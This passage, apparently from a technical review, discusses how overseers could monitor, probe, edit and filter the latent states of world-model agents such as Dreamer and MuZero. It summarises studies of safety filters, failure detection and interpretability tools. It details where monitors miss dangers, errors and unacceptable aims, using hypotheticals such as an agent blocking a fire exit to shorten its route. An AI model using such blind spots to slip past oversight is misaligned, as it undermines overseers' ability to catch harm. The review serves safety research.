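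MuZero's plan can be read directly from its search tree. In board games, its latent states also keep a grid layout, so edits to single squares are conceivable. But the effect of an edit could not build up over several moves, as it does in the DRC, because MuZero computes a new root state for each move. Encoded and unrolled states can also lie in different regions of latent space, so an edit direction that works at the root may have a different effect at a node five moves deep.

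Existing work on editing the latent states of Dreamer and similar models has not run this test. Zhang changed the predictions of IRIS but did not measure an agent's actions. Yao and colleagues changed imagined frames. Benfeghoul and colleagues changed the latent state of a running agent, but only to improve its play.

Memory Maze would be a good environment for testing whether such edits change an agent's memory. Researchers could edit hₜ so that a probe decodes a remembered object's location as a different corridor, then watch which way the agent goes when it has to fetch that object. They could compare the result with random edits of the same size to see whether the content of the edit mattered. They could also check for side effects by having the agent fetch the other objects, and vary the delay between the edit and the trip to measure how long the false memory lasts.

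## Could a monitor detect failure or danger from latent states?

A monitor is a program that watches an agent and raises an alarm or steps in. It reads latent states without changing them, so it avoids having to find an edit that does exactly what the overseer intended. But its designer has to decide what it should detect. If the agent drives a forklift, the monitor could look for prediction errors, such as the world model predicting normal braking on a wet floor. It could look for physical danger, such as the forklift being about to hit a shelf. It could also look for aims the overseer would reject even if every prediction is right and nothing gets damaged, such as blocking a fire exit to shorten the route.

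The studies below test whether monitors can detect errors and physical danger, mostly on robots. None tests whether a monitor can detect an unacceptable aim.

### What a monitor could read

| What the monitor reads | Agent | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value or reward | Both | A coming loss of reward | Harm that costs no reward |
| Predicted continuation | Dreamer | A coming end to the episode | Harm that doesn't end the episode, and whether an ending is a success or a crash |
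| Decoded imagined future | Dreamer | Where a series of actions leads | Anything the latent state omits, and errors that look plausible |
| Search tree | MuZero | The lines of play behind a move | The situation at the end of each line |
| Trained probe | Both | Any variable with labelled examples | Variables that nobody labelled |
| Gap between predicted and encoded state | Dreamer | An error in the latest prediction | Errors that no observation has yet exposed |

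If blocking the exit doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent's predicted value stays high. MuZero's values are also least accurate for actions it rarely takes. A probe of encoded states can score perfectly even when the model's predictions are wrong.

Decoded futures are easy to read, so people can easily miss the errors in them. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) points out that such a future can look fluent and plausible even when it has no connection to reality. The error can start in the encoder, the dynamics or the decoder, and later stages amplify earlier errors, so the final image doesn't show where the error started.

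### How a latent safety filter works

The nearest practical test of such a monitor comes from robotics, where a latent safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces those it rates as dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds one using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control-theory method that finds the states from which failure is already unavoidable.

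1. Train a world model on recordings that include failures, such as toppled blocks.
2. Label the recorded observations as safe or failed, and train a classifier ℓ on their latent states. Its output is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
3. Train a safety value V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, together with a fallback policy that chooses the safest action.
4. Before each action, predict the next latent state. If its V is above a small threshold, let the action through. Otherwise, use the fallback policy's action.

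The safety value satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }

where z′ is the latent state that the model predicts after action a. V is the lowest safety margin the robot will reach if it always takes the safest action from now on. Suppose a block has started to tip. Nothing has fallen yet, so ℓ is 0.8, but even the best action leads to a state with a V of −0.5. The minimum is −0.5, which marks the situation as lost although the camera shows no failure.

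In one recorded run from Nakamura and colleagues' simulation, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when two blocks began to tip. The classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, when the blocks lay on the table.

### Failures with and without the filter

That simulation used a DreamerV3 agent that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The agent's reward included a penalty for knocking over the red blocks, but it still knocked them over in 36% of 50 runs. With the filter, which read the latent state of the agent's own world model, this rate fell to 20% and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. With so few runs, some of the difference could be chance. An alternative filter that estimated the risk of failure let a red block fall in 28% of runs. A stricter threshold lowered this to 22%, but the agent then left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

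Nakamura and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles, using DINO-WM as the world model. They trained one policy on unsafe ways of lifting the bag. That policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

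The same filter also corrected a person steering the arm by remote control. It evaluates where an action leads, regardless of why a policy or a person chose it.

The filter depends on what the world model has learned. It still worked with Skittles bags of new colours, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the dynamics model could not predict how they would move.

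### Situations outside the training data

A world model can predict a safe future when an unfamiliar danger lies ahead. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives towards a forbidden area that never appeared in the training data. In the model's prediction, the car jumps to a safe place as soon as it enters.

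To catch such cases, Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next latent state and measured their disagreement:

uncertainty = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

If every network predicts the same wide spread of outcomes, the measured uncertainty is zero, because the spread reflects randomness in the environment. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, the measured uncertainty is large. The filter treats any prediction with uncertainty above a threshold as a failure and steers away from it.

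They tested this on a DreamerV3 agent that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and uncertain predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding the uncertainty measure removed a third of the failures that the plain filter let through, but it also made the filter override the agent about five times as often. Seo and colleagues chose the threshold so that uncertainty would rarely exceed it in familiar situations. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee the filter will catch unfamiliar situations.

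Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a DreamerV3 world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low until the car crashed, but the distance between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the next observation rose sharply.

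Cao and Bansal built a filter on this distance. From recent errors it computes a radius q, then uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the predicted state ẑ:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

The filter rarely intervenes while predictions are accurate, because q is small, but it intervenes more readily as predictions start to fail and q grows. In a simulated task where a robot arm could knock over a vase, Cao and Bansal decoded the worst state within the radius and saw a toppling vase, so an overseer can use the same calculation to see why the filter intervened.

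Cao and Bansal also replayed recordings of a real robot arm using a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. In the vase task under changed conditions, however, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, though it often left the task unfinished. Cao and Bansal's method also can't react until it observes an error, which is too late if the first error causes the damage.

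*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) bases its detector on a similar comparison in DreamerV2, the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. A high divergence means that the observation differed from the prediction.

### Dangers missing from the latent state

A safety filter cannot react to a danger that its input does not show. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate, with a filter that had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With a Dreamer world model trained only on ordinary camera images, the filter left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. It lifted the pan every time when the model also received infrared images, which show temperature.

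Overall accuracy would have hidden much of this problem. A linear probe on the encoded camera images correctly labelled 87% of situations as safe or unsafe, mainly because most of them were safe. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe cases equal weight, accuracy was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also estimated that camera images remove 22% of the uncertainty about safety, while infrared images remove 80%.

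Training could fix part of the problem. Kim and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the infrared image from the camera image alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera, though earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. The model apparently learned from the extra training that lifting the pan cools the wax, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was.

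Some dangers are visible only once it is too late. In a second task, which used a model other than Dreamer, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. With only a camera, the model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake in only one of 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues then lowered each filter's alarm threshold until it missed few spills. Both then let the robot pour from a full bottle in 14% of trials. The camera-only filter had to raise an alarm at a spill probability of 2% to reach that rate, and it allowed 18% of harmless pours from an empty bottle, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

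A latent state can also omit a danger that is clearly visible in the camera images. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) had a planner steer a ball through a maze containing a block. The block appeared in the images, and the world model was trained to predict its own next latent state. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They compared three filters.

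| What the filter reads | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| Latent state trained with safety labels too | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

The block is a real counterpart to the lamp in the earlier example, but it matters for safety. A filter using the world model's latent state could not tell any of the pairs apart. An overseer who looked only at the overall error rate would not have noticed this failure, because Mootz and colleagues had set every filter's threshold to accept about 2% of hazards, and most hazards involved the maze walls. The planner reached 72% of its goals both without a filter and with the filter that had its own encoder, compared with 39% with the filter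 that used the world model's latent state.

These figures come from one environment and one world model. Dreamer's reconstruction loss should make it more likely to encode a visible block, but the result is a good reason not to rely on the agent's latent state alone when the camera images are available.

### When the world model remembers and the actor forgets

A monitor can also read the wrong part of the agent. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks one after another, with three random seeds. The agent kept all its old experience for further training, yet in every run it forgot the second task, which was to find a way past a wall. Its final scores on that task were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6.

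The predictions for that task had barely changed. Nijjer measured how well the reward head separated successful steps from steps without reward, before and after the later tasks. After those tasks, the separation was 99%, 106% and 101% of its original level. Predictions of when an episode would end also stayed accurate, and the critic's values for old tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91.

An overseer who tested only these predictions would have concluded the agent could still do the task. The critic's values would have been misleading, since they should reflect what the current actor can achieve. Monitoring predicted rewards while the agent acted would have worked better, because when Nijjer ran the reward head on the failing agent's own episodes, it correctly predicted no reward for the failures.

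Nijjer froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined rollouts, to confirm that the model still held what the task required. Training the actor to imitate the best rollouts restored the skill in all three runs, while standard reinforcement learning on the same imagined data did not restore it in any of them.

The latent states drifted during training, however, and the reward head kept working because it trained along with them. A frozen probe would not adapt in this way. In a harsher test without stored experience, Nijjer froze a competent actor while the world model learned a second task, and the actor's score on the first task fell to between 0 and 0.07. An overseer would therefore need to refit or at least recheck a monitor whenever the agent trains further.

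Nijjer's work also exposed a trap for monitors that score imagined futures. In a task with lava, 99.7% of the 15-step rollouts ended before their last step, but the model kept producing states after the end. A simple score that included those states rated some fatal rollouts among the best, and 10% to 38% of the rollouts it selected had walked into the lava. A better score multiplies each predicted reward by the probability that the episode is still running:

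score = Σ γᵗ · pₜ · rₜ

where pₜ is the product of all continuation predictions before step t. Nijjer also had to rank rollouts that reached a reward above those that only had a high predicted value at the end, because the critic was too optimistic about futures in which nothing had yet been achieved.

These experiments used small grid worlds and three seeds, so it is unclear whether larger agents forget in the same way.

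### Predicted rewards fifty times too high

Reward predictions stayed accurate in Nijjer's experiments, but they can also fail badly. In the single-author preprint *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) trained DreamerV3 with five seeds on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. After 500,000 steps, the average imagined reward was 50 times the average real reward (1.50 versus 0.030). The agent had learned to reach states that the model wrongly predicted to be rewarding. The gap almost disappeared when the agent received frequent rewards for getting closer to the goal.

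The exact ratio may be unreliable. The reward in AntMaze is normally 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so an imagined average of 1.50 is either an impossible reward per step or a total over several steps. If it is a total, the ratio is meaningful only when the real figure is a total over the same number of steps.

Khassanov also reports that the KL divergence between posterior and prior gave an early warning. It fell from 1.00 to 0.15 over the run, about 50,000 steps ahead of the growing gap between imagined and real reward, with a correlation of −0.91. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions are strongly correlated. The six published averages give a correlation of about −0.86 with no time lag. The ratio had already reached 50 at 100,000 steps, the first measurement after the start, when the KL divergence was still 0.65.

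KL divergence normally falls in successful training too, because the model gets better at predicting its next latent state. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* predicts that it will approach zero in familiar situations. To serve as an alarm, the divergence would have to fall differently in agents that are about to fail than in agents that are learning well. Comparing predicted rewards with real ones is a more direct check when the real rewards are available.

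One of Khassanov's proposed remedies is to give the KL term more weight once the divergence drops below 0.5 nats. This would have little effect in standard DreamerV3, where both KL losses switch off below 1 nat, as Keller and colleagues explain. Khassanov predicts that combining this with two other remedies would shrink the gap about 14-fold, but that figure comes from a model, not an experiment.

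### Detecting an aim the overseer would reject

MuZero and Dreamer don't produce written reasoning that an overseer could check for signs of an unacceptable aim, so a monitor has to rely on their internal states and predictions.

A safety filter can help if an agent's aim has a visible result that someone anticipated. With *AnySafe* (2025), an overseer can specify a failure while the robot is running by supplying an image of the failure, such as a forklift parked across a fire exit. The filter would then block that result, whatever the agent's reason for pursuing it. It wouldn't reveal that the agent was looking for shortcuts, or stop the agent from finding a different shortcut.

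In Dreamer, the latent state may not contain the agent's aim, because a separate network, the actor, chooses the actions. Two actors with opposite aims could share one world model, and after the same history they would receive the same latent state, apart from random sampling. A monitor would therefore also have to examine the actor. It could let the actor choose actions inside the world model and check the predicted outcomes, though errors in the model would affect the result. This is an inference from Dreamer's design.

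MuZero's latent state is more likely to contain information about the agent's aim, because MuZero computes its value and policy prior directly from that state. But a predicted value of 0.9 gives only the amount of reward expected, not what the agent would do to earn it.

The Sokoban probes of Bush and colleagues, which decoded where an agent was going to push its boxes, come closer to detecting aims, but their labels came from the agent's later moves. A probe for unacceptable aims would need reliably labelled examples of agents with such aims. These are harder to label than a spill in a photograph, because the same drive past a fire exit can serve an acceptable or an unacceptable aim.

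A monitor can be trained on successful runs alone, without examples of failure. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to estimate how much of a task remains from the internal activations of π0.5, a robot policy that takes images and written instructions and has no separate world model. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule. In simulation and on real robots, a failed run got a higher alarm score than a successful one about 78% of the time.

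This detects a robot that isn't making progress. The alarm doesn't distinguish a robot that has dropped an object from one that is pursuing a different goal. A robot that finished its task on schedule while also doing something forbidden would not set it off.

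## Can these models be trained or instrumented to be easier to read?

Developers can make a latent state easier to read by adding a term to the training loss, such as MuZero's decoder and consistency losses or the ball loss of Lu and colleagues. They can also leave the training unchanged and build better tools for reading the latent state. A training method is most useful to an overseer if it doesn't weaken the agent and makes even variables that nobody chose in advance readable.

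### Putting a probe into the loss

Instead of fitting a probe to a frozen network, Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained the two together:

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ (W·r − f)²

Here r is the network's memory, f holds the true values of the chosen variables, W holds the probe's weights, and λ sets how much the probe's error counts.

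The network had to predict the video game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes. Its only observations were the distances to the nearest obstacle in 180 directions, which a separate network compressed to eight numbers. The probe had to recover the bird's height, vertical speed and rotation.

Making the network easier to read did not make its predictions less accurate. Prediction error on both training and test data fell as λ rose to 64, and a network with the probe predicted about as well as one twice its size without it. The three supervised variables became easier to decode, as did variables left out of the loss, apparently those describing the pipes. With ordinary training, these had been no easier to decode than they were from an untrained network.

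Zahorodnii then unrolled the network from a chosen moment in the game. Adding the probe to the loss made predictions drift less while the bird flew between pairs of pipes, but not while it passed through a pair. The bird is most likely to crash while passing through, so the method did not help when an overseer would most want it to.

The ordinary networks were also unstable. At most 10% finished training without diverging, compared with 30% to 62.5% of those with the probe, depending on size. Some of the benefit may come from stabilizing training, in which case a model that already trains stably, such as DreamerV3, would gain less. No agent used these networks, so the effect on play is unknown. The closest result for Dreamer is from Memory Maze, where training the world model to predict object positions raised the agent's score.

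### Supervising the positions of objects

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) added a similar term to LeWorldModel. In the test task, the agent pushes a red ball towards a target while white balls bounce around by themselves. Standard LeWorldModel had the lamp problem here too, but this time with the object the agent has to move. With one white ball, its latent states reflected the white ball's position but not the red one's.

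Their remedy is a small network, or head, that has to recover the objects' positions and sizes from the latent state. If several objects look identical, the head can't know which is "ball 1", so its target is a sum that doesn't depend on their order:

target = Σᵢ [ cos(ω·bᵢ), sin(ω·bᵢ) ]

where bᵢ holds the position and size of object i, and ω takes several fixed values. After training, the developer can discard the head.

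Zhu and colleagues measured readability by taking pairs of observations and correlating the distance between their latent states with the distance between the objects' positions. The planning results on the ball tasks are for goals four steps away.

| Task | Success, standard | Success, with head | Correlation, standard | Correlation, with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One white ball | 1.1% | 92.4% | 0.247 | 0.506 |
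| Three white balls | 2.7% | 81.2% | 0.351 | 0.476 |
| Six white balls | 1.9% | 67.2% | 0.007 | 0.377 |
| Push-T | 91.2% | 95.2% | 0.138 | 0.144 |
| TwoRoom | 84.0% | 86.0% | 0.410 | 0.425 |
| Reacher | 84.8% | 89.6% | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Robot arm and cube | 66.4% | 70.0% | 0.020 | 0.003 |

Correlations on the ball tasks improved substantially, but not for every ball. With one white ball, the correlation for the red ball rose from −0.01 to 0.43, while that for the white ball fell from 0.42 to 0.33, although the head supervised both. One likely reason is that every object contributes to the same latent distance, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others.

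Success also rose on the other four tasks, but each rate comes from about 250 episodes, and each gain is small enough to be chance. The correlations barely changed. Zhu and colleagues call the latent spaces for Reacher and the cube collapsed, which is too strong. Their measure shows only whether latent distances follow physical distances, and Maes and colleagues had used a linear probe to recover the cube's position from LeWorldModel almost perfectly.

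The experiments don't show whether unsupervised variables became more readable, because every ball was a target in the ball tasks, and Zhu and colleagues give only one correlation for each of the other tasks.

### Sparse codes without labels

*LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) needs no labels. It changes LeWorldModel so that about 30% to 65% of the numbers in each latent state stay active and the rest are exactly zero.

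The effect of sparse states on planning depended on the size of the network that predicts the next latent state. On Push-T, sparse and ordinary states worked about equally well with large transformer predictors. With simpler predictors, sparse states raised the success rate by 11 to 57 percentage points. With the simplest predictor, planning failed with both kinds of state.

To test readability, Kuang and colleagues used a world in which a dot moves through zones with different forces. They compared which numbers were active at two positions:

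overlap = (numbers active at both) / (numbers active at either)

The overlap was high within a zone and dropped sharply at its border, even when the image didn't show the zones. A linear probe given only the list of active numbers could identify the zone 94% to 99% of the time, while the sizes of those numbers were better for decoding the exact position. The probe's accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the dot's position determines its zone. The sharp drop at invisible borders is stronger evidence that the model had organised its code around how the dot moves.

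On the robot-arm task, changes in which numbers were active correlated at 0.87 with the arm's movement but only 0.05 with contact between gripper and cube. Kuang and colleagues then added a loss that discourages the active set from changing between successive frames. The correlation with contact rose to 0.61, the correlation with movement fell to 0.40, and planning success did not fall. Sparsity made the code tidier, but getting it to reflect contact also required someone to know that slow changes were the interesting ones.

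### Does the agent use the readable version?

Adding a probe's error to the training loss teaches the network to make a variable readable, but it doesn't require the rest of the network to use the readable version. In a latent state of 192 numbers, training could set aside three for the bird's height, speed and rotation, while the model computed its predictions from a harder-to-read version in the other 189. The probe would score perfectly, yet editing the three numbers wouldn't change the predictions. In an unfamiliar situation the two versions could also disagree, and the overseer would be reading the one the model doesn't use.

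The results so far count against the extreme form of this objection. Zahorodnii's networks predicted better with the probe, and an isolated copy could not have caused that by itself. However, the extra loss may have improved layers that feed both the copy and the version the model uses. An unused copy is less of a risk in LeWorldModel, because the planner compares whole latent states and every number in them affects its choice. The objection is more serious for Dreamer and MuZero, because Dreamer's actor and MuZero's prediction function can learn to ignore any part of the latent state. The higher score in Memory Maze suggests that Dreamer's actor benefited from the added information about objects, but it doesn't show that the actor read this information from the same part of the latent state as the head.

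The head's size also matters. Zhu and colleagues kept theirs to two layers because the encoder again represented objects poorly when the head was slightly deeper. A powerful head can extract the information it needs from a poorly organized latent state, so training does little to improve the encoder.

A direct test would delete what the probe reads and see whether anything changes. For a linear probe with direction w, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

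z′ = z − (w·z) · w

If deleting the direction a probe reads changes the agent's predictions and actions no more than deleting a random direction does, the agent probably wasn't using that direction. None of these three studies reports such a test.

Developers can also make the planner use the readable version of the latent state. Singh did this in TwoRoom by scoring plans with positions that a linear probe decoded. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping their prediction head after training and using the positions it predicts to penalise plans that lead to collisions. An overseer would then know that the decoded positions affect the plan, although those positions could still be wrong.

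### What a sparse autoencoder could find

A probe finds only what its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder looks for structure without labels, by rewriting each latent state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, give the standard loss:

loss = ‖x − D·f‖² + λ · Σ |fⱼ|

Here x is the vector to be explained, f lists how active each feature is, and each column of D is one feature's direction in latent space. The first term makes the features add up to x, and the second pushes most of them to zero. f is usually longer than x, because networks seem to store more features than the vector has entries, in overlapping directions. A researcher still has to work out what each feature means, typically by looking at the situations that activate it most.

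In MuZero's board games, the latent state has a separate set of numbers for each square, so a researcher could train one autoencoder on all the squares. A single 19×19 Go position would supply 361 examples. One of the learned features might mean "this stone is about to be captured". The training data would have to include unrolled states as well as encoded ones.

Dreamer's memory hₜ is one vector with no such layout. It is a natural target for untangling because it holds information about what the agent can no longer see. But Sobotka and colleagues found that a small part of the latent state already carries what the agent remembers, so there may be less to do.

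The sampled part zₜ is already sparse. If it consists of 32 codes with 32 options each, it has 1,024 numbers, of which 32 are nonzero. A researcher could skip the autoencoder and collect the frames in which each option is active. However, an option may have no clear meaning, or its meaning may depend on the other codes and on hₜ, which the decoder also receives.

No published study seems to have trained a sparse autoencoder on the latent states of MuZero or Dreamer. The evidence comes from other systems.

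### Autoencoders on mazes and robots

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that read a maze as a list of connections between squares and write out the path. These sequence models have no learned dynamics that an agent could plan in. Earlier work had struggled to change the behaviour of similar models by pushing along probe directions, so Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead.

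One model had a separate feature for each connection, while the other represented each connection with two features, one specific to it and one shared by all connections. A probe trained to detect a connection would mix the two, so pushing along the probe's direction would also disturb the shared feature. Spies and colleagues think this explains the earlier failures.

Spies and colleagues then switched single features on or off to see whether the model would act as if the maze had changed. Adding a connection worked better than removing one. In the two-feature model, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals never did, but the removals could not have worked because they required mazes with more connections than that model could handle. The study doesn't compare autoencoder features with probe directions on the same networks, and they still needed labels to match features to connections.

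*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to seven robot policies. Four are world-action models, which learn to predict what will happen as well as what to do, and three predict only actions. The paper sorted the autoencoders' features into memorised features, which are tied to particular episodes or objects, reactive features, which describe the present, and predictive features, which point to later states or actions.

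In the world-action models, 2.7% to 17.0% of features for the current image were predictive, compared with 0.3% to 1.2% in the other models. In the part of LingBot-VA that represents imagined futures, the share was 53.2%. This is partly expected because the test for a predictive feature includes its similarity to later latent states. LingBot-VA was the slowest model, taking about 4.7 seconds to choose a batch of actions, compared with 0.1 seconds for the fastest policy without a world model.

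Much of what the autoencoders learned would be little help to an overseer. In one case, 94% of the features never became active. In the world-action model Cosmos Policy, at least 80% of the active features were memorised, so an overseer could learn little from them about a new situation. Mai and colleagues assigned the labels with a classifier trained on a hand-checked sample and did not switch features on or off, so they call their evidence associative rather than causal.

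### A shared toolkit

Researchers have mostly rewritten their analysis code for each new world model. Challagundla and colleagues built WorldModelLens to avoid this. Each supported model has to provide the same four functions: encode an observation, advance the latent state, supply an initial state and draw a sample. The software can then record any latent state by name and time step, overwrite it, and replay the rollout to see what changes. Probes and sparse autoencoders use the same interface.

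The software supports Dreamer versions 1 to 3, Dreamer's predecessor PlaNet, TD-MPC2, IRIS, Decision Transformer, I-JEPA and an early world model by Ha and Schmidhuber. The list does not include MuZero or Dreamer 4. MuZero's functions h and g would fit the interface, but the software stores rollouts as single sequences, so someone would have to add a way to represent the search tree.

The software is at an early stage. Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated it only on I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions, and some of the supported models are re-implementations that don't load the published weights. The researchers say the software is fast enough to leave running in a control loop because it slows each step by about 12%, but that is when it is attached and recording nothing. Recording everything made each step take 6.7 times as long, and the slowdown from a real monitor would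 fall somewhere in between.

### Dreamer 4 and tools built for transformers

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which replaces the RSSM with a transformer. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, though it succeeded in only 0.7% of hour-long episodes. Its world model was accurate enough for a human player to complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it.

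Most methods for interpreting language models were designed for transformers, and some carry over to transformer world models such as Dreamer 4. Researchers can record what each layer computes, overwrite it, or train a sparse autoencoder on it. Actions enter Dreamer 4 as tokens in the same sequence as the images, which removes one of the obstacles that Challagundla and colleagues describe to using language-model tools.

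Other methods need changes to work on world models. Researchers often read a language model's intermediate layers by translating them into words from its vocabulary. IRIS has a comparable list of discrete tokens, but Dreamer 4 represents images with continuous numbers, so it has no such list. Dreamer 4 also generates each frame in four passes, starting from random noise, so the same feature could mean different things at different passes. A probe or autoencoder trained on clean frames might therefore fail on imagined ones.

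Attention maps, which show the tokens a transformer attends to, are unreliable as explanations. In their I-JEPA test, Challagundla and colleagues ranked image patches by how much attention they received and by how much they affected the prediction, and the two rankings barely agreed.

The biggest change in Dreamer 4 is that its memory is no longer a single vector hₜ that can be probed or edited. In Minecraft, its context covers 192 frames of 256 image tokens each, or about 49,000 tokens, and any of them may hold part of its memory. To remove a key from that memory, an overseer might have to edit every frame in which the key appeared. But the model's predictions stay consistent for only about 9.6 seconds, so there is less old memory to check. Only one layer in four compares different moments in time, which narrows the search for where the model retrieves a memory.

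Dreamer 4 represents the agent's task in separate agent tokens, which should help an overseer. These tokens can attend to the world model's tokens, but the world model's tokens can't attend to them. The task therefore affects predicted futures only through the actions the agent chooses, so a monitor looking for the agent's aims should examine the agent tokens and the policy.

Second, Hafner and colleagues freeze the transformer while the agent practises in imagination, and train only the policy and value networks. A probe fitted just before that stage would keep reading the same representation, which would avoid the drift that Nijjer found in DreamerV3. However, the improved policy may still reach situations the probe was never trained on. Hafner and colleagues also report a small gain from training the whole transformer during this stage, so a developer who wanted the best score would have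 a reason to give up the stable representation.

These are inferences from the design, but outsiders can now begin to test them. An unofficial reproduction, *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)*, provides a trained world model and agent for a simple ball-in-cup task.
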